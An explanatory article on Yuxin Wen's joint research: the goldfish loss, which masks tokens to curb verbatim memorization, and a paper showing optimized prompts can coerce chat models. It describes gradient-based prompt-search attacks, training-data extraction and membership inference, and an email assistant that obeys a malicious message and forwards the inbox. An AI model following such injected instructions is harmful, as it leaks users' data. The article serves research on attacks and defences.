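# Yuxin Wen's joint research on memorization in language models and on attacks that force their output

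## Who Yuxin Wen is and what the two papers build on

Yuxin Wen is a machine-learning researcher who trained in Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland and works on the privacy and security of neural networks. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, learn from large collections of text and sometimes reproduce passages word for word. A user who has an algorithm choose the wording of a prompt can also often get output that the model's developers tried to prevent. Wen co-authored a paper on each problem. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proposes the goldfish loss, a change in training that keeps a model from memorizing whole passages. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (Geiping, Stein and colleagues, 2024) shows that optimized prompts can force many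 kinds of output from a chat model.

### Wen's career and part in the papers

Goldstein is a professor of computer science and directs the university's Center for Machine Learning. The University of Maryland's *Thomas Goldstein* profile lists large-scale optimization, the search for settings that make some quantity as small or as large as possible, as a main field of research. Both papers involve optimization, since one changes the quantity that training minimizes and the other searches for an input that makes a chosen output likely. Members of the group work on language models, computer vision, privacy, and attacks on machine-learning systems. The University of Maryland's undated *Group* page lists Wen as a student with the topics "Computer vision, AI safety". *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (Wen, Huang and colleagues, June 2025) has the latest dated affiliation,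 which is the University of Maryland, and notes that Wen did the work during an internship at Google.

Wen is the second of eleven authors on the goldfish paper, which Abhimanyu Hans led, and the fifth of six on the coercion paper, which Jonas Geiping led. Geiping and Goldstein are the only other people who co-wrote both papers. Geiping was a postdoctoral researcher in the group and is now in Tübingen.

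Several researchers share the name Yuxin Wen, and bibliographies mix them up. The *Yuxin Wen* page on dblp, a large computer-science bibliography, lists these papers alongside studies of potato leaf diseases and solar power forecasts, which are easy to rule out. Two papers on adversarial attacks and robustness, written with Kui Jia, are harder to rule out because their subject is so close. But Jia supervised the doctorate of another Yuxin Wen, who joined Tencent AI Lab in 2022 according to the homepage *Yuxin Wen*, so both papers are very probably by that researcher. The goldfish and coercion papers list Goldstein as an author, which identifies them as the work of the Yuxin Wen discussed here. The *Yuxin Wen* account on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, belongs to the Goldstein lab's organisation there and also lists the 2023 paper on prompt search described below.

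Wen had already worked on memorization and attacks in earlier first-authored papers. A 2022 paper was about recovering users' data from federated learning, in which many people train a shared model without handing over their files. Two 2024 papers dealt with image generators that reproduce their training images, and with membership inference, working out whether a given text or image was in a model's training data.

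### How a language model comes to memorize text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words drawn from a fixed vocabulary. One of the models in the goldfish paper has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities of coming next. After "The ferry left at", the token "noon" might get a probability of 0.3, "dawn" 0.2 and "goat" almost nothing. To write text, a program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. It can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, or it can always take the most probable token, which researchers call generating at zero temperature.

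Training sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine these probabilities. The training program runs the model over real text and checks, at each position, how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The training loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a model with weights $\theta$, it is

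$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\theta)$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before the $i$-th. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. One at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. The program then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, shifts all the weights a little that way, and moves on to the next batch of text.

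Much of what a model learns to lower its loss is useful on any text, such as grammar, facts and how a news report differs from a recipe. But the loss on a particular passage is lowest when the model gives every token in it a probability close to 1, which it can do by storing the passage. Training on a passage once shifts the weights once, and the shifts from millions of other passages partly undo this, but a passage that occurs fifty times repeats the shift fifty times. Small increases in the probability of each token make copying much more likely, because a word-for-word copy needs every token right. At a probability of 0.9 per token, the model reproduces a run of 50 tokens in full about once in two hundred attempts. At 0.999, it does so 95% of the time.

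In *FictionalQA*, which Wen also co-authored, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) call the effect of repetition the most widely corroborated result in research on verbatim memorization, a model's ability to reproduce a passage of its training text word for word. They tested this effect with documents about invented events, which no model could have seen before. They trained models on these documents repeatedly, mixed into ordinary web text at about 5% of each batch, and tested whether the models could reproduce the last 50 tokens of each document. At first the models almost never reproduced an ending exactly. With more repetition they began to reproduce the endings of the training documents, while the rate stayed near zero for held-out documents about the same events. When fiction made up 50% or 100% of each batch, the models appeared to go straight to memorizing, with no period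 in which they learned anything more general. Wen and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which memorization rose with the size of the model and varied with the length of the passage.

Such repeats are common outside the laboratory, since a syndicated news story may appear on dozens of sites under different headers. Removing duplicates before training helps, but Hans and colleagues point out that near-copies are hard to catch at the scale of the web. They see three risks in the copies that remain: customers may receive text or code that belongs to someone else, providers may be distributing a model that contains copyrighted work, and the model may output private information.

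### Measuring memorization

The goldfish paper concentrates on extractable memorization. The tester cuts a training passage in two, gives the model the first part, lets it continue at zero temperature, and compares the result with the real second part. Suppose that the training text contained the sentence "The old ferry left Aldmouth at noon carrying nine goats", and that the tester supplies the first five words. (Real tests use much longer passages.) The scores for four possible continuations would be:

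| Continuation | Exact match | Rouge-L |
|---|---|---|
| at noon carrying nine goats | yes | 1.0 |
| at noon with nine goats | no | 0.8 |
| goats nine carrying noon at | no | 0.2 |
| before dawn without any passengers | no | 0.0 |

Exact match is the percentage of passages that the model completes perfectly, with no credit for partial matches. Rouge-L measures the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The second continuation shares four words out of five, "at noon … nine goats". The third has all the right words but in reverse order, so the longest shared sequence is one word.

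Exact match is easy to interpret, but a single changed word is enough to avoid a match, which would hardly satisfy the owner of a copyrighted page. Rouge-L catches near-copies, but it seldom falls to zero on passages of realistic length, because any two English texts share some common words in the same order. A raw score therefore means little until the tester knows what a model would score without having seen the passage. Hans and colleagues get that baseline from a comparison model trained in the same way but without the test passages.

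Neither measure detects whether a model has learned the content. A model that answers "nine" when asked how many goats the ferry carried, but cannot recite the sentence, shows what Kirchenbauer and colleagues call factual memorization. Users generally want models to remember facts, so a good remedy for copying should preserve this ability.

The test is also limited in what it can rule out, because the tester must already have the passage and tries only its true opening. Hans and colleagues chose this set-up as a worst case that is easy to reproduce under controlled conditions, but they note that other researchers have seen models output training text without such an opening. How much training text a model outputs depends on the prompt, and attackers write prompts as well as ordinary users.

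### What a chat model receives and what an attacker can do with it

A chat model is a language model trained further for conversation. Its input is still a single sequence of tokens, called the context. The context starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions. For example, a travel company might tell its assistant to discuss only bookings and to keep these instructions secret. The user's message comes next, and the model then generates its reply one token at a time, adding each token to the context before generating the next. Special tokens separate the parts. If the operator connects the assistant to a mailbox or a search engine, the emails or web pages go into the same sequence.

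Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow the operator's rules. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge sample answers and developers adjust the model's weights to make preferred answers more probable. This makes unwanted answers unlikely, but the model can still produce them. Geiping and colleagues cite Wolf and colleagues (2023), who proved under certain assumptions that, even after such training, any behaviour with a nonzero probability can be brought out by some sufficiently long prompt.

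The proof doesn't show how to find the prompt, which is much easier with access to the weights. Someone who can only send messages to a company's server has to guess, look at the reply and guess again. An attacker who has downloaded an open model can compute the exact probability of any output. They can also compute gradients, this time holding the weights fixed, to see how a change in the input would change that probability. Researchers call this white-box access, and it matters directly for the many businesses that run open models. Closed models can be attacked too, because prompts that attackers optimise on several open models at once sometimes work on others, though this takes much more computation.

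### Searching for a prompt with gradients

The search is difficult even with access to the model's weights. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>36</sup> different eight-token prompts, far too many to try. Gradients can guide a search through quantities that vary smoothly, but tokens are discrete, so no token lies a tenth of the way from "noon" to "dawn". However, the model represents each token internally as an embedding, a list of numbers that can vary smoothly.

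Wen was first author of an early attempt to exploit this in large models, *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023), with Neel Jain, John Kirchenbauer, Micah Goldblum, Geiping and Goldstein. A hard prompt consists of real tokens that a person can read and paste elsewhere, whereas a soft prompt is a set of embeddings that need not correspond to any text. The paper's method used gradients to search for a hard prompt that serves a chosen goal. According to Geiping and colleagues, methods of this family compute a gradient on the embeddings, pick actual tokens close to where it points, and repeat.

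The 2023 paper's stated purpose, given in its subtitle, was "prompt tuning and discovery" rather than attack. But its search works the same way whether the goal is a useful prompt or a harmful one, and Geiping and colleagues list the paper among the gradient-based strategies for attacking language models. They also list GCG, the optimiser by Zou and colleagues (2023), which they used for most of their own attacks, and they trace this family of methods back to work from 2018 to 2020. Wen also worked on defences in 2023, as a co-author of *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*.

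### Text in the weights and text in the context

A language model stores a memorized passage in its weights during training, so every copy of the model contains it, and a few opening words may be enough to make the model output it. Getting rid of the passage requires changing the training or editing the model afterwards. Hans and colleagues argue for preventing memorization during training and keeping later editing for "last-mile touchups".

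A model can repeat its system prompt without having memorized it, because the prompt is part of its input. The same is true of a user's documents. Geiping and colleagues describe an email assistant that follows the instructions in a malicious message and copies the whole inbox into a new email to that message's sender. The emails in the inbox need not have been in the training data, so a remedy for memorization such as the goldfish loss would not protect them.

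The two papers use similar terms for different things. "Extractable memorization" in the goldfish paper refers to training text stored in the model's weights, while the "extraction attacks" in the coercion paper target text in the model's context.

An optimised prompt can also extract training text stored in a model's weights. Hans and colleagues mention a definition proposed by Schwarzschild and colleagues in 2024, under which a training passage counts as memorized if an adversarial prompt shorter than the passage can make the model produce it. The prompt must be shorter because a long optimised prompt can force a model to output a string of random numbers it never saw in training, so such output is not evidence of memorization.

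## How leaving tokens out of the loss prevents word-for-word copying

A word-for-word copy needs every token right, so a training method can prevent copying by keeping the model from learning only some of the tokens scattered through a passage. The goldfish loss does this by leaving one token in k out of the training loss. Hans and colleagues tried values of k from 3 to 128 and used k = 4 unless they said otherwise.

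### One training step and one attempt at copying

Training starts in the usual way. The program runs the model over the whole, unaltered passage and obtains a probability for each token given the tokens before it. It then applies a mask $G$, a list with a 1 for every token that counts and a 0 for every token to leave out, and averages the loss over the tokens that count:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{goldfish}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i \,\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\theta)$$

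Here $|G|$ is the number of supervised tokens, those with a mask value of 1. If every mask value is 1, the formula becomes the ordinary training loss.

If each word in "The old ferry left Aldmouth at noon carrying nine goats" is one token and every fourth token is left out of the loss, the loss skips "left" and "carrying". Training on this sentence then doesn't raise the probability of "left" after "The old ferry". Both words stay in the input, so the model still reads the whole sentence and predicts "Aldmouth" from "The old ferry left", and that prediction counts toward the loss. The model learns how to use "left" from the many other texts in which the word is included in the loss.

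Suppose someone later gives the model the words "The old ferry". It can predict the next word only from general patterns in English, which might favour "crossed" or "sank" over "left". If it writes "crossed", the context no longer matches the passage, and what the model learned about the word after "The old ferry left" no longer quite applies. If it happens to write "left", it can keep copying the passage, but only until the next masked token.

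To illustrate this, Hans and colleagues trained one model on the first chapter of *Harry Potter* with the standard loss and another with the goldfish loss. They prompted both with the opening sentence up to the word "thank". The standard model continued with the book's text, but the goldfish model wrote "you", ended the sentence and generated a remark about families in the press that is not in the book.

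### Which tokens to leave out

The simplest choice is a static mask, which drops every k-th token by position. A random mask drops each token with probability 1/k and makes a new selection each time the passage appears. A hashed mask uses a hash function to turn the h tokens just before a position into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same tokens. It drops the token at that position if the number is below 1/k.

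The three masks differ when a text occurs more than once. Suppose that a second website prints the ferry sentence with one extra token in front. The entries for the random and hashed masks are examples of what they might drop:

| Mask (k = 4) | Dropped in the first copy | Dropped in the second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Static | left, carrying | ferry, noon |
| Random | old, noon | Aldmouth, goats |
| Hashed (h = 2) | at, nine | at, nine |

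With the static mask, the extra token shifts every position by one. The loss for the second copy therefore includes each token that was dropped from the first, so the model learns the whole sentence from the two copies.

The random mask fails to prevent memorization even when the copies are identical. At k = 4, it has a one in sixteen chance of dropping a given token in both of two copies, and a chance of about 10<sup>-30</sup> of dropping it in all of fifty. On average, each token counts toward the loss in 37 or 38 of the fifty copies, so the model still learns the complete passage, but a little more slowly. Ordinary dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, has the same weakness, and Hans and colleagues cite earlier findings that it does not prevent memorization in language models.

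When they compared the masks, however, the random one had only slightly worse memorization scores than the others at the same k, so the case for hashing depends more on the reasoning about repeats than on that comparison.

Choosing the length h of the hashed context involves a compromise. If h is too short, the mask can keep the model from learning ordinary knowledge. Hans and colleagues give the example of "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power". With h = 7, only the seven words before "Power" determine whether it is left out of the loss, and if their hash falls below 1/k, the model may never learn to finish the name. With a longer context, the hash also depends on the words before the name, which vary from text to text, so the loss includes "Power" in most of its occurrences.

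If h is too large, the hash is not properly defined for the opening tokens of a document because too few tokens precede them. A large h also makes the mask more sensitive to small differences between copies. If two copies have different headers, for instance, the first h tokens of the shared text still have part of the header in their context, so the mask on those tokens can differ between copies. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open language model trained with h = 50, describes this kind of failure.

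Hans and colleagues chose h = 13. Other researchers already treat a shared run of 13 tokens as a sign that test material has leaked into training data, because runs of that length seldom recur by chance. Hans and colleagues also recommend normalizing the text before hashing, so that an invisible difference such as a non-breaking space does not change the mask. Kirchenbauer, Wen and others used hashes of this kind in a 2023 paper to watermark the output of language models.

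### The probability of a perfect copy

A short calculation shows how masked tokens add up. Let p be the probability that the model gives to each supervised token of a memorized passage, and q the probability that it gives to each masked token, which it has to infer from context. Among n tokens about n/k are masked, so a model that samples at random reproduces all n with probability

$$p^{(1-1/k)\,n}\; q^{\,n/k}$$

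Hans and colleagues set p = 0.999, q = 0.95 and k = 3 and compared lengths of 16 and 256 tokens. The other entries in this table follow from the same formula:

| Length of the copy | Standard loss | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 98.4% | 75.3% | 80.5% | 96.0% |
| 256 tokens | 77.4% | 1.06% | 3.1% | 51.8% |
| 1,024 tokens | 35.9% | 1 in 80 million | 1 in a million | 7.2% |

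The protection grows with the length of the text, so it suits articles and book chapters but is much weaker for short strings. At k = 4, a five-token telephone number has about a one-in-four chance of containing no masked tokens, in which case the model can learn it as easily as under the standard loss.

The result also depends heavily on q. A value of 0.95 is high for most prose, where the next word is seldom that predictable, but it may be too low for licence texts or computer code. Hans and colleagues suggest dropping more tokens from the loss for such material. The formula also assumes random sampling, but they generated text at zero temperature in their experiments. In that setting, copying depends on how often the model's first choice at a masked position is the original token.

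### Two experiments

Hans and colleagues' first experiment was meant to make memorization as likely as possible. They took LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's pretrained open model with seven billion weights, and trained it further on 100 Wikipedia articles of about 2,000 tokens each, going through the set 100 times. The model reproduced 84 of the articles word for word when trained with the standard loss, and none when trained with the goldfish loss at k = 4.

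The goldfish model still remembered a good deal of the articles. Hans and colleagues report average Rouge-L scores of 0.96 for the standard model, 0.51 for the goldfish model and 0.26 for the original model without the extra training. The goldfish model had learned fragments of the articles but could not join them into a complete text. No developer would train on so little text so many times, so this was a severe test of the method but gives little idea of how much copying to expect in practice.

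The second experiment was closer to normal training. Hans and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion weights from scratch on 20 billion tokens, nearly all of them web text that each model saw once. They mixed in 2,000 Wikipedia passages of 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, each repeated 50 times. The comparison model trained on 20 billion tokens of web text alone. At k = 3 and k = 4, the goldfish models' Rouge-L scores mostly overlapped with the comparison model's. At larger values of k, the goldfish models reproduced more of the passages.

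According to the model card for the released models, tomg-group-umd's *Goldfish Loss*, the repeated passages total about 204 million tokens including padding, roughly 1% of the training text. This matches 100,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so each passage probably filled its own training sequence. If so, every repeat began at the same position, and the experiment could not have revealed the static mask's weakness with shifted copies.

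In *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs*, Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi (2025) tested the models that Hans and colleagues had released, to compare the goldfish loss with a method of their own. The standard model completed 7.8% of the passages exactly and followed the original for an average of 74 characters before its first error. The models trained with k = 3 and k = 4 completed none exactly and made their first errors after an average of 13 and 15 characters. At k = 32, the model still completed 2.55% and followed the original for 58 characters, so dropping 3% of the tokens gave only partial protection.

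### Where the copies break off

These results show that the method works, but the models might have stopped copying for another reason, such as having fewer supervised tokens to learn from. To test this, Hans and colleagues found the first token where the model's output differed from each of the 2,000 repeated passages, then checked whether the mask had dropped that token in training.

| k | Tokens dropped | First departures at a dropped token, hashed mask | First departures at a dropped token, static mask |
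|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 77.6% | 94.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 81.4% | 92.5% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| 32 | 3.1% | 50.0% | 73.7% |
| 128 | 0.8% | 40.8% | 51.1% |

The mask drops tokens regardless of how hard they are to predict. If it had no effect on copying, the share of first departures from the training text that fall on dropped tokens would be close to the share of tokens dropped, or 25% at k = 4. With the hashed mask, it was 81.4%. The percentages fall as k rises, but they exceed chance by a larger factor. At k = 128, fewer than 1% of tokens were dropped, yet 40.8% of first departures fell on them. This is strong evidence that the dropped tokens themselves break the copy.

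With the hashed mask at k = 4, most of the model's copies had diverged from the original by the fourth token, although the model had seen each passage 50 times. At k = 128, it reproduced 63 of the 2,000 passages exactly.

Some copies diverge from the original text at supervised tokens, which are the ones that counted in the loss. In the *Harry Potter* example, the goldfish model diverged at the word "very", which was supervised according to the list that Hans and colleagues print. The model may not fully memorize even a supervised token, so each one is another point where the copy can diverge.

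### The cost in training and quality

Hans and colleagues tested the 1.1-billion-weight models on six standard benchmarks of commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension. They found no systematic difference between the goldfish, standard and comparison models, except on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the comparison model did poorly because it had not seen the Wikipedia passages. Training on the passages raised the score as much under the goldfish loss as under the standard loss, which suggests that the model learned their content despite the missing tokens. Models this small, trained on this little text, are weak to begin with, so a modest drop in quality might not show up on these benchmarks.

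Validation loss, the average loss on text kept out of training, is more sensitive. After the same amount of input text, the goldfish model at k = 4 was behind the standard one, because a quarter of the tokens had taught it nothing. With the same number of supervised tokens, the two finished almost level. The relation between the two counts is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)\times \text{input tokens} = \text{supervised tokens}$$

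so 20 billion supervised tokens at k = 4 require 26.7 billion input tokens, a third more. At k = 3 the addition is a half. The first version of the paper gave 200 and 267 billion for the same comparison, and the final version corrected both figures. Training one of the small models on 20 billion tokens took 1,280 hours of processor time on graphics chips, so a third more text would add about 430 hours.

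A developer can feed in the extra text through larger batches or more training steps. With larger batches, the validation loss followed almost the same curve as in standard training. With more steps, the goldfish model had a lower validation loss for most of the run, which Hans and colleagues attributed to a learning rate that stayed high for longer.

Prashant and colleagues measured the effect of not making up for the tokens left out of the loss. The released models were all trained on 20 billion input tokens, and their average loss on the test text was 3.435 for the standard model, 3.495 for the goldfish model at k = 4 and 3.541 at k = 3. On average, the goldfish models gave the correct next token a probability about 6% (k = 4) and 10% (k = 3) lower than the standard model did.

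Dropping fewer tokens from the loss reduces the extra training text needed to compensate. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports tests with only 2% of tokens dropped, which would require about 2% more text. Hans and colleagues also suggest using the goldfish loss only on documents from high-risk sources or late in training, so that all tokens in the rest of the text count toward the loss.

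### Deduplication and differential privacy

Developers have two older ways to reduce memorization during training. One is deduplication, which removes repeated text beforehand and is very effective for the effort involved. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated sequences that occurred ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as sequences that occurred once. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) cut the output of memorized text about tenfold with no loss of quality, and training took less computation because there was less text to process.

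Deduplication can miss near-copies, because a common method removes only exact matches of at least 50 tokens and a few altered words are enough to hide a copy. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) tested what models learn from such copies by planting 100-token passages in a model's training text, with ten versions of each. The study used membership inference to measure how well the model remembered the passages, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. Ten identical copies gave 0.90, ten copies with four tokens changed in each gave 0.87, and a single copy gave 0.59. The goldfish loss can act on copies that deduplication misses if they share runs of text longer than h tokens, so a developer can use both methods.

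Unlike the goldfish loss, differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. The training program limits how far any one example can shift the weights and adds random noise, so that the finished model would be nearly the same without that example. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights, this way from start to finish. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) tested about a million training samples and detected no memorization. But the model performed roughly as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11%, while a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy scored 40%.

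The guarantee also covers each 1,024-token sequence separately. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's announcement that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. Repeated text is also less protected. Training on one sequence can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 7, apart from a minute exception. For a passage that appears in seven sequences, the limit is above a million, which is no practical protection.

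In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. The model completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for a larger Google model trained on similar data without differential privacy. Hans and colleagues had suggested that the goldfish loss might do better than differential privacy on frequently repeated text, because the hashed mask drops the same tokens each time a passage appears.

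## What the goldfish loss leaves exposed and how it works in larger models

At k = 4, the loss still includes three quarters of a passage's tokens, and training on them leaves traces in the model's weights. Hans and colleagues attacked their own models to find out how much an attacker could learn from those traces.

### Recognizing a training text

Hans and colleagues tested whether an attacker can tell training texts from others, which is called membership inference. They used the 2,000 Wikipedia passages that their small models had been trained on 50 times and 2,000 others that were not in the training data. The simpler of their two tests computes the model's average loss on a text and classifies the text as training data if the loss is low. The zlib test divides that loss by the text's size after compression with zlib, a common compression program. Repetitive text compresses well and is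 easy for any model to predict, so the division makes the attacker less likely to mistake it for training data.

The table gives the share of training passages that each test detects when the threshold is so strict that only 0.1% of unseen passages, or two in 2,000, cause a false alarm:

| Training | Loss test | zlib test |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Goldfish, k = 3 | 3.45% | 69.5% |
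| Goldfish, k = 4 | 8.45% | 88.5% |
| Goldfish, k = 8 | 54.55% | 95.75% |
| Goldfish, k = 32 | 92.2% | 99.35% |
| Standard loss | 97.6% | 99.75% |

The loss test's apparent failure against the goldfish loss at k = 4 is largely an effect of the strict threshold. Suppose an unseen passage has an average loss of 3 per token, and the model has learned the supervised tokens of a training passage so well that their loss is close to zero. The masked quarter still has a loss of about 3, so the training passage averages about 0.75. That is far below a typical unseen passage, but a few unseen passages, such as repetitive lists, may score as low. With only two false alarms allowed, they determine the threshold. The zlib test corrects for these passages, so the training passages can be distinguished again. Even with the loss test, a randomly chosen training passage has a lower loss than a randomly chosen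 unseen one 99.6% of the time at k = 4.

Fifty repetitions make detection much easier than it would be for most training text. In the 2024 *Mosaic Memory* experiments, detecting a passage planted only once was not much better than guessing. However, neither of the two tests uses the mask. An attacker who knew the hash function could work out which tokens were supervised and average the loss over those alone, and a goldfish model trains on those tokens just as a standard model does.

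### Searching for the missing tokens

An attacker who controls how the program picks tokens can use a beam search instead of generating at zero temperature. A beam search extends several partial continuations at once and keeps the ones with the highest total probability. Hans and colleagues ran it with 30 continuations, starting from the true opening of each passage. The model trained with k = 3 still resisted extraction. At larger values of k, the beam search recovered more text than ordinary generation did, and the gain increased with k.

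The spacing of the masked tokens explains this. A wrong guess at a masked token may at first look more probable than the right one. But after the right guess, the model gives the supervised tokens that follow probabilities close to 1, so the right continuation can become more probable than the others. At k = 32, about 31 supervised tokens come before the next masked one, but at k = 3 there are only two, so the right continuation can easily drop out of the best thirty.

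An attacker can also search for a better prompt. Hans and colleagues prompted their models only with the true openings of passages, whereas Schwarzschild and colleagues count a passage as memorized if any prompt shorter than the passage makes the model produce it. Goldfish models might do worse under that definition. At k = 4, about 64 tokens of a 256-token passage are masked, so a prompt that conveyed only those tokens would still be much shorter than the passage, though an optimiser might not be able to find one.

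### Paraphrases and facts

The goldfish loss does little to stop a model from reproducing a text's meaning. Hans and colleagues compared the models' continuations with the originals using BERTScore, which uses word embeddings to measure how closely two texts match in meaning. The goldfish model at k = 4 scored 75%, the standard model 97% and the comparison model 5%.

Hans and colleagues conclude that paraphrases of training text may still leak. The score probably overstates the amount of real paraphrase, because broken fragments of the original wording also raise it, and the goldfish model produced many of them. Still, the method should be expected to allow paraphrase, because a model can learn from the supervised tokens that a ferry carried nine goats, and from other texts how to put that into a sentence. This is desirable for an encyclopedia article but not for a medical record, since a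 reworded diagnosis reveals as much as a copied one.

Wen's later joint work looks more closely at this kind of learning. *FictionalQA* pairs invented events with questions, so a tester can check whether a model knows a fact separately from whether it can recite the document. The cross-modality study that Wen led in 2025 used invented people, each with a picture and a written description. Wen and colleagues took models that handle both images and text, trained them on one form, and tested them on the other. Facts carried over, but the models recalled them noticeably better in the form they had learned them in. Test results for what a model knows about a person therefore depend partly on how the tester asks, as they do for verbatim memorization.

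### Copies that differ slightly

If one token differs between two copies of a text, the hash changes for each of the next h positions, so the two masks match there only by chance. If the mask drops one of these tokens from the loss in the first copy, the token has a 75% chance of being included in the second at k = 4, and a 98% chance at k = 50. With enough slightly different copies, the model eventually trains on every token. Hans and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

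How much this matters depends on what models learn from near-copies and how common near-copies are. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), the journal version of the *Mosaic Memory* study, measures the effect of a near-copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact copy. In four models with one to three billion weights, the fraction was 0.60 to 0.65, depending on the model, when 10 tokens of a 100-token passage were replaced with random ones. With 50 tokens replaced, it was still 0.13 to 0.19. For paraphrases written by other language models, it was only 0.13 to 0.34, and it was higher when they shared more of the original wording. Memorization of this kind therefore depends mainly on shared tokens, and shared meaning adds little.

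These measurements do not involve the goldfish loss, but changed tokens can alter its hashed mask, which depends on the preceding h tokens. If 10% of the tokens differ at random, the 13 tokens before a given position are all unchanged with probability 0.9<sup>13</sup>, or about 25%, so with h = 13 the mask reliably stays the same for only a quarter of the tokens. With h = 50, this falls to 0.5%, and the hashed mask behaves almost like a random one.

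Near-copies are also common. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a training collection from which its makers had already removed near-identical documents. For each sequence they picked that occurred about 1,000 times word for word, they found about 4,000 more versions within 14 edits. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ in little more than the name. Removing every exact match of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 versions per sequence within 20 edits. These sequences are repeated unusually often, but the collection contains over 700,000 that occur at least 1,000 times.

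### Models with up to 405 billion weights

Hans and colleagues left open whether the goldfish loss would work in models much larger than theirs. Larger models memorize faster. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Yixuan Xu and colleagues found that under the standard loss, a model with one billion weights needed about 64 repetitions of a book excerpt before reciting much of it. A model with three billion needed about 32, and one with eight billion about 16. They extrapolate that two or three might be enough at 70 billion.

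Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing AI*, extended the test to models with up to 405 billion weights. Nine of the goldfish paper's eleven authors, including Wen, took part, so this is not an independent check. The group trained released Llama models further on three sets of 200 long Wikipedia articles, which each model saw once, four times and six times respectively. They held out a fourth set for comparison. An article counted as memorized if the model reproduced its last 50 tokens exactly.

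With the standard loss, models of up to 13 billion weights memorized less than 1% of the articles on average, even after six passes. The two models with 70 billion weights memorized 47% and 67%. They memorized about 5% after a single pass, which removing duplicates cannot prevent. When Singh and colleagues repeated the training with the goldfish loss at k = 2 and h = 13, memorization fell to about the level measured on the set kept out of training.

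In the 405-billion-parameter model, memorization still rose slightly during training. Before the experiment began, this model could already recite over 10% of the held-out set, evidently because it had seen Wikipedia in its original training. Singh and colleagues think it had also memorized the masked tokens then. The goldfish loss prevents a model from learning the masked tokens during the training that uses it, but it does not remove what the model already knows. Developers who adapt an existing model can therefore expect less protection for text the model has seen before. The experiment also used a severe setting, k = 2, which drops half of all tokens, so a developer would need twice as much text to make up for them.

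Xu and colleagues tested a much lighter mask, with k = 50 and h = 50. They trained models with one, three and eight billion weights from scratch on 83 billion tokens, of which 2% came from books on Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright works. Each book excerpt was 8,192 tokens long and appeared in training between 1 and 128 times, with 500 excerpts at each level of repetition. Given 50 tokens, the standard model with eight billion weights reproduced the next 8,000 without an error for 248 of the 500 excerpts that appeared 128 times.

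Over 500-token continuations, most of these excerpts had a Rouge-L score above 0.95 in that model, while scores in the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. Unrelated book passages score about 0.18, so the suppression was strong but incomplete, and scores still tended to rise with model size and repetition. The goldfish loss did not clearly reduce quality. The largest goldfish model did better than its standard counterpart on most benchmarks, and results for the smaller models were mixed.

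### Apertus

Apertus is a family of open models from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, with versions of 8 and 70 billion weights. Its developers trained both versions on 15 trillion tokens with the goldfish loss, again at k = 50 and h = 50. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) say they wanted to prevent memorization during pretraining because later remedies are fragile. They cite attacks that fine-tuned chat models on a small dataset and thereby recovered thousands of training examples.

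The developers planted Gutenberg excerpts in the training text up to 128 times and prompted the finished models with 50 to 5,000 tokens from them. Neither model's Rouge-L score rose noticeably above the level for unseen books. The larger model scored 0.178 on unseen excerpts and 0.188 on those repeated 128 times. At zero temperature, the model often repeated itself in loops, which could have lowered the scores artificially, so Hernández-Cano and colleagues also picked tokens at random from the more probable ones. This produced text almost as varied as the books, and the scores stayed at the baseline.

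The result shows that Apertus doesn't recite these excerpts, but the goldfish loss may not be the only reason. At k = 50, masked tokens are on average 50 tokens apart, so a model that had learned all the supervised tokens should often copy dozens of tokens before its first error. But the longest run that the larger model's output shared with the original averaged only six or seven tokens (about 1.3% of a 500-token continuation), compared with five for unseen books, so the model seems to have barely memorized the excerpts.

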